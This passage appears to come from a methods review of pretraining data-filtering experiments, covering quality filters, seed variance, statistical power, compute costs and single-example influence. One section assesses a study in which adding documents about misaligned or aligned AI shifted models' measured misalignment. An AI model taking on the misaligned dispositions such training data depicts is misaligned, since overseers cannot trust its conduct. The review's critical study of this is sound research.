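The "unfiltered" corpus in both experiments is already heavily filtered. DCLM keeps only 1 or 2 percent of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and drops the rest as spam, repetition, foreign-language text or poor writing. A topic filter then removes 8 or 9 percent of the text that passed these quality checks.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested how much such quality filters help. They drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions.

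| Filter | Share of the sample kept |
|---|---|
| At least two common English words | 50.4% |
| Little repetition | 45.3% |
| English only | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb (these and similar rules) | 13% |
| DCLM (RefinedWeb plus deduplication and a quality classifier) | 2.1% |

They then trained models of several sizes on each version, many times over, and measured the loss on three other collections of text. Models with 15 million weights had lower loss when trained on four of the filtered versions than on the raw sample, and longer training showed no sign of changing that. At 330 million weights or more, models trained on the raw sample eventually had lower loss than those trained on any of the five filtered versions. A model with a billion weights trained on the raw sample had the lowest loss.

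Mohri and colleagues added web pages with their words in random order to the training data. After about 11 billion training tokens, a 330-million-weight model did better with most of these additions than without them. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a larger model can still learn from scrambled text which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris".

Removing harmless text can raise or lower general scores, depending on the size of the model and the length of training. A small model may improve when a topic filter happens to remove poor text, which would hide part of the damage from losing the target data. A larger model trained for many passes over its corpus may get worse from losing harmless text, which would exaggerate the damage. Matched random removal corrects for this only if the random text is of similar quality and the control model has the same size and training length.

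Repeated text is probably a small problem in the two 6.9-billion-weight experiments. Mohri and colleagues' raw sample overtook the filtered versions only after many passes over the same text, and these models were trained on most of their corpus only once. Training on a tenth of the text twice should do little harm compared with training on new text. The models' stable scores on general benchmarks are consistent with this. However, replacing the filtered text also changes the mixture of topics. In the AI experiment, every topic that survived the filter became about 10 percent more common, including fiction and news about people behaving well or badly.

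### One model per condition

Both teams' error bars don't include variation between pretraining runs. O'Brien and colleagues repeated their attacks three or four times on the same trained models, and Tice and colleagues averaged over eight ways of wording and ordering each question. Tice and colleagues say they couldn't afford to train with several seeds, and O'Brien and colleagues released one model for each filter.

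With one run per condition, a gap is significant at the 5 percent level only if it is at least 2.8 times the standard deviation between seeds, assuming scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both conditions. The table applies this rule to the main results.

| Comparison with the unfiltered model | Gap | Seed standard deviation must be below |
|---|---|---|
| Weak biology filter, multiple choice | 9 points | 3.2 points |
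| Weak biology filter, cloze | 10 points | 3.5 points |
| AI text removed, article questions | 14 points | 5 points |
| Misaligned AI added, article questions | 6 points | 2.2 points |
| Aligned AI added, article questions | 36 points | 13 points |

Seed variance probably doesn't explain the biology results. Madaan and colleagues' ten 7-billion-weight models had standard deviations of 0.1 to 2 points on four benchmarks, and the target test is similar, with many separate facts. All four filtered models also scored lower than the unfiltered one on both versions of the test. However, the released checkpoints suggest that models with the same pretraining filter share their pretraining, so these are not four independent runs. All four are also compared with the same unfiltered model, and if that model happened to score high, every gap would be too large.

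The evidence on AI behaviour needs more caution. Tice and colleagues cite *PolyPythias* as evidence that training is stable across seeds, but *PolyPythias* found that stability in average scores over many separate skills. The test Tice and colleagues use has thousands of questions about roughly one disposition, so a seed that shifts the disposition could shift most of the answers together. The gender-bias scores of the BERT copies, for example, varied a lot between seeds.

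Tice and colleagues' capability results also vary more than one would expect. Their 11 models scored between 54 and 69 percent on PIQA, a test of everyday physics, after fine-tuning, with a standard deviation of about 5 points. Madaan and colleagues' seeds differed by only 0.4 points on PIQA, though those models had no fine-tuning. Adding aligned documents throughout training lowered PIQA from 66 to 55 percent on unfiltered text but left it at 66 on filtered text. Tice and colleagues mention that a different data order may have caused such swings. With one run each, it is impossible to tell whether the added documents or the data order lowered the score.

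The 36-point effect of aligned documents would remain even with large seed variance, and it has some replication: in a separate pretraining run on filtered text, including those documents reduced misalignment from 31 to 4 percent. The evidence that misaligned documents make a model worse is weaker. Before fine-tuning, they increased misalignment by 6 points on the article questions and almost nothing on the textbook questions. After fine-tuning, the model trained on them was 13 points better than the unfiltered one.

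Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. But when they added misaligned documents only in midtraining or in the final phase, the fine-tuned models were 9 points worse than the unfiltered model. Either timing or one unusual pretraining run could explain both results. The most direct test would be to train a second model with misaligned documents throughout, from another seed.

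## What the runs cost and how to spend a fixed budget

One more pretraining run would help to settle what the misaligned documents did to Tice and colleagues' model, but runs of that size are expensive. A common rule of thumb puts training at six arithmetic operations per weight per token. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about $10^{15}$ of these operations a second, and large runs often achieve something like 40 percent of that. For $P$ weights and $T$ training tokens,

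$$\text{H100-hours} \approx \frac{6PT}{1.44 \times 10^{18}}$$

A model with 6.9 billion weights and 550 billion training tokens therefore takes about 15,800 H100-hours. At an assumed rental price of 3 dollars an hour, each run costs 47,000 dollars, and 25 seeds cost 1.2 million dollars. A model with a billion weights and 20 billion tokens takes about 83 hours and costs 250 dollars. Training all eight sizes of Pythia with 25 seeds each, at the 300 billion tokens that Biderman and colleagues used, would cost about 2.3 million dollars.

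The rule greatly underestimates training time for small networks. It gives under an hour for the 67-million-weight networks of Dai and colleagues, which took 21 hours on average. Training probably took longer because batches of 32 sentences leave most of the chip idle.

### Conditions, seeds and cost per run

The cost of an experiment is roughly

$$\text{cost} = \text{conditions} \times \text{seeds} \times \text{cost per run}$$

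where a condition is one version of the training data.

| Study | Weights per model | Runs | Cost per run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misra and Mahowald | 97M | 114 | 21 GPU-hours | 2,400 GPU-hours |
| Dai and colleagues | 67M | 275 | 21 H100-hours | 5,700 H100-hours |
| Sellam and colleagues, original and from-scratch models | 110M | 50 | 1,728 TPU-hours | 86,400 TPU-hours |

The chips differ in speed, so the totals aren't directly comparable.

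Dai and colleagues' main design has 255 runs. Five are the reference networks, 150 were trained with either the influential sentences or the matched random ones removed (15 phenomena, two groups, five seeds), 75 without the sentences that the keyword search picked, and 25 without direct evidence. Another 20 runs tested a smaller removal of 20,000 sentences. Comparing all 15 phenomena with the same five reference networks, instead of training separate baselines for each, saved 70 runs. The one-sided sign-flip test reached significance with five seeds. A two-sided test would have needed a sixth seed, which would have added 51 runs and about 1,060 H100-hours.

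The formula leaves out some large uses of compute. Reproducing the experiments of Sindlinger and colleagues would take about 730 GPU-hours, but the team used 1,730, counting failed and repeated runs. Testing can also take a lot of compute. Sellam and colleagues used about 208 GPU-hours per pretrained model for fine-tuning and benchmarks, on top of the 1,728 TPU-hours of pretraining.

Tuning also adds to the cost. Misra and Mahowald trained six networks per corpus, three of them only to find a good learning rate. With one fixed learning rate, they could have trained six seeds per corpus instead of three for the same money. Since one rate may not suit every corpus, a compromise is to tune on the full corpus and one altered corpus, and use the result for the rest.

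### How many seeds an average needs

The power of an experiment is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Suppose scores vary between seeds with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the true effect is $\Delta$. For a two-sided test at the 5 percent level with 80 percent power, the number of seeds per condition is approximately

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

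With a standard deviation of 2 points and an effect of 3 points, $n$ is 7. The formula treats $\sigma$ as known, so the $n$ it gives is slightly too low for small samples. In a t-test, seven seeds per condition give about 73 percent power, and passing 80 percent takes nine.

The number of seeds needed grows with the square of $\sigma$, so it depends heavily on which ability a researcher tests. Dai and colleagues' five reference networks show how much $\sigma$ can differ between phenomena in the same networks.

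| Acceptable sentence in the test pair | Standard deviation between seeds | Seeds per condition to detect 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| "Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer" | 2.5 points | 11 |
| "Should I ever join?" | 4.2 points | 31 |
| "A lot of actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves" | 7.9 points | 109 |
| "It's herself who Karen criticized" | 8.7 points | 132 |

For "Carl cures those horses", the standard deviation was only 0.5 points, so two or three seeds would be enough. These standard deviations are rough because each comes from five networks, and they may be too low because the networks all read the data in the same order. A large $\sigma$ matters less when the effect is large. Removing influential sentences lowered the score on the "herself" pairs by 44 points, which a few seeds can detect even with a standard deviation of 8.7.

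In a paired design, where the scores of paired runs have correlation $\rho$, the formula for the number of pairs is

$$n = \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{\Delta^2}$$

For the same example of a 2-point standard deviation and a 3-point effect:

| Correlation between paired runs | Pairs needed (formula) | Pairs needed (paired t-test) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 4 |

Researchers can probably get a high correlation between two runs by resuming both from a late checkpoint. They shouldn't count on one when both runs start from scratch with the same seed, because the few correlations measured directly in that case were near zero or negative.

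### Abilities that only some runs learn

When runs split into those that learned an ability and those that didn't, the quantity to compare is the share that learned it. If the shares are $p_1$ and $p_2$, with average $\bar p$, the number of seeds per condition is

$$n = \frac{\left[1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right]^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

If 80 percent of full-corpus runs and 40 percent of filtered runs learn an ability, $n$ is about 23 runs per arm. Fisher's exact test, the usual choice for counts this small, needs about 28. So even when filtering halves the chance of learning an ability, showing this convincingly takes more than 50 runs, not counting a control.

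Measuring the margin on each minimal pair instead of counting correct answers reduces the noise within each group of runs, but it doesn't solve this problem because most of the variance is between groups.

### Dividing thirty runs

Suppose a researcher can afford 30 runs for the reflexive experiment. In the table below, the smallest detectable effect is the one a t-test would detect 80 percent of the time if the standard deviation between seeds is 2 points. The next column gives the chance that Fisher's test would detect a drop from 80 to 40 percent in the share of runs that learn the rule.

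| Division | Smallest detectable effect | Chance of noticing the drop |
|---|---|---|
| Full and filtered corpus, 15 seeds each | 2.1 points | 45% |
| Full, filtered and random removal, 10 seeds each | 2.6 points | 25% |
| Full with 6 seeds, filtered and random removal with 12 each | 2.4 points (filtered against random) | 39% |
| Five conditions, 6 seeds each | 3.6 points | 8% |
| Ten conditions, 3 seeds each | about 6 points | 0% |

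Dropping the random-removal control makes the experiment more sensitive, but then the researcher can't tell the effect of losing reflexives from the effect of losing any 2 million tokens. That might be acceptable for a removal this small, since random removal barely changed scores in Dai and colleagues' experiment. It would be too risky for a filter that removes 9 percent of the corpus, most of it technical writing.

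The third row is usually the best choice. The specific effect is the difference between the filtered and random-removal runs, so most of the seeds should go to those runs. The full-corpus runs are mainly needed to show that the network learns the rule at all. Six are enough for that, and they also allow a comparison between the full and filtered corpora, with a smallest detectable effect of about 3 points. Each of the 12 random-removal runs should remove a different random sample, which adds almost nothing to the budget and prevents one unlucky draw from affecting the whole group.

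With five conditions, the researcher could add two filtered corpora with known numbers of reflexive sentences restored, to measure how much the sentences her filter misses matter. This is worth the lost sensitivity if she expects a drop of 20 points and doubts her filter, but not if she expects a drop of 3. Ten conditions with three seeds each suit a search for large effects that she plans to retest. Fisher's test can't reach significance when comparing two conditions with three runs each, whatever the result.

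None of these divisions reliably detects the drop in the share of runs that learn the rule. A researcher who suspects runs will split this way should use a network that takes less compute to train, or choose a size at which nearly every full-corpus run learns the rule.

### Measuring the effect of a single training example

The same problem is much harder to overcome when measuring what a network learned from one sentence. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* illustrates this with a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. The researchers removed one training example at a time, predicted how the network's output would change, and retrained to check. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was close to zero for individual runs, but it rose with averaging over many seeds and approached 90 percent with hundreds of seeds per version of the data. They conclude that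 removing one example has a real, predictable effect, but that the effect is tiny compared with the differences between runs.

Detecting the effect of a single training example quickly becomes infeasible for language models. Dai and colleagues' 60,000 influential sentences had a combined effect of about 12 points, or 0.0002 points each if they contributed equally. With a seed standard deviation of 2 points, the sample-size formula gives about 1.6 billion runs per condition to detect one sentence. In general, if an example's effect is inversely proportional to corpus size, the number of seeds needed grows with the square of corpus size.

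Removing training data can also change the variance between seeds, not just the average output. The researchers ranked random subsets of the training data twice, by how much removing them changed the average and by how much it changed the variance. The top tenths of the two rankings shared 8 percent of their subsets in the concrete task and 11 percent in a digit-recognition task, about what chance would give. Finding data that make results less stable therefore requires a separate analysis and more seeds. Detecting a doubling of the standard deviation takes close to 20 seeds per condition.

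Fixing the seed avoids some of the noise, and Speck and Shepard (2026) tried it with a small language model in *Learned, Then Lost*. They trained 32 copies of GPT-2 with 124 million weights on 2.5 billion tokens, using eight seeds in each of four conditions. Each run took 9.8 hours, for a total of about 315 hours. In three conditions, they replaced one of the 256 rows of text in the batch at step 200 of 9,536. The new row contained a 194-token passage about a real stand-in drummer for the Beatles, a similar passage about an invented Beatles pianist, or a string of random characters. The fourth condition kept the original row. Runs with the same seed had identical weights up to that step and read the same text afterwards.

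They compared how well two networks predicted a passage, one that had read it and one that had read the other passage. The differences in loss are in nats per token.

| | Invented pianist | Real drummer |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage after 50 steps | 0.039 | 0.044 |
| Advantage at the end of training | 0.010 (p = 0.25) | −0.009 (p = 0.71) |
| Smallest effect detectable at the end | 0.025 | 0.079 |

An advantage of 0.039 means the network gave the right token about 4 percent more probability on average. The advantage appeared in all eight seeds, so a single reading had a measurable effect, but Speck and Shepard could no longer detect it by the end of training.

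The evidence that the effect faded is good for the pianist, because the experiment would have detected an advantage of the original size at the end. The evidence is weak for the drummer, because the smallest detectable effect is almost twice the original advantage. The network might have kept everything it learned without this being detected, and ruling that out would take about 21 seeds. Confirming the pianist's remaining advantage of 0.010, if it is real, would take about 40 seeds.

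Comparing the altered runs with the unaltered baseline would have been misleading. At the end of training, the altered network differed most clearly from the baseline on a passage it had never read. Replacing the row had changed the network in some general way unrelated to the passage's content. The run with the other passage is the right control because it shares that change.

Sharing a seed also didn't reduce the noise in their main planned measure, the loss barrier, which is how far the loss rose as they gradually blended the weights of two finished networks. The barriers for the two Beatles passages with the same seed had a correlation of only about 0.07. Speck and Shepard conclude that money for more runs should go to more passages instead of more seeds. An extra passage costs the same as an extra seed and shows whether the result holds for other text. In most of the grammar experiments,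 too, a second construction would often be more informative than a tenth seed on the first.

The distance between weights is a poor shortcut for measuring an example's influence, because a network's weights can move a long way without much change in how it behaves. The altered networks ended up 44 percent as far from their baselines as networks with different seeds are from each other, but the loss barriers were only 3 percent as high as those between seeds.

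### Influence scores as a cheaper first step

Influence functions can rank every sentence without extra training runs. Dai and colleagues scored 2.4 million sentences for 15 phenomena and five networks in 190 hours on L40S chips, which are slower than H100s. The training runs took 5,700 H100-hours, and retraining once without each sentence would have taken about 51 million.

Scoring takes more compute as the corpus grows. Sindlinger and colleagues found their full corpus too expensive to score, so they scored a sample of 5 million sentences. Such a sample could easily miss a few rare sentences that matter a lot.

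The scores rank groups of sentences better than they predict how much accuracy will drop when a group is removed. A sensible use of the budget is therefore to score the corpus with a few baseline networks, which the experiment needs anyway, and to retrain for only a small number of groups.

### When a small model can stand in for a large one

The other way to save money is to train smaller models. If the number of training tokens grows in proportion to the number of weights, as is common practice, the cost of a run grows with the square of the number of weights. A model one tenth as large then costs about one hundredth as much to train.

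Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested how well small models predict the effect of data on larger ones. They trained language models with 40 to 760 million weights on ten different corpora and measured each model's loss on six test sets. Ranking the corpora by loss generally gave much the same order for models with 57 million weights as for the largest models, which need 175 times as much compute. The smallest models, which need 370 times less compute than the largest, gave a similar order on four of the test sets but a poor match on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both involve answering questions.

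A small model's loss could track the large model's even on tests where the small model did no better than guessing. So a researcher working with a small model should compare losses or probabilities, because accuracy may show no difference.

This is encouraging, but the ten corpora differ far more than two versions of Wikipedia with and without reflexives. Some were single sources, and others came from methods that select useful documents. A small model that can tell these apart might miss a change in 2 percent of the text. Khaddaj and colleagues also used small models to choose individual training documents for the largest one. The benefit began to shrink once the small model had only a quarter of the large one's compute, a much smaller gap than 175 times. Small models therefore seem more reliable for coarse choices between corpora than for fine choices within one.

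Some effects also change with scale. In Sindlinger and colleagues' experiments, removing reflexives did far more damage at larger token budgets. The quality filters that Mohri and colleagues tested helped small models but eventually hurt larger ones.

A small model's result is most likely to carry over when:

- the small model can already do the task, or its loss on the task clearly responds to the data
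- the effect has the same direction at two or three small sizes, and its size isn't changing quickly between them
- the claim is about direction or ranking, since the number of points will probably differ

None of these guarantees that the result will hold for a much larger model, so it is worth keeping part of the budget to test that directly. If the 30 runs in the earlier example are of a 760-million-weight model, three of them take as much compute as 525 runs of a 57-million-weight model. The researcher could use that compute to try 20 conditions on the small model with 26 seeds each, nearly enough to detect a drop from 80 to 40 percent in the share of runs that learn an ability. The other 27 large-model runs would give nine seeds each for the full corpus, the most interesting altered corpus and its random-removal control. The smallest effect she can detect in the large model rises only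 from 2.6 to 2.8 points.
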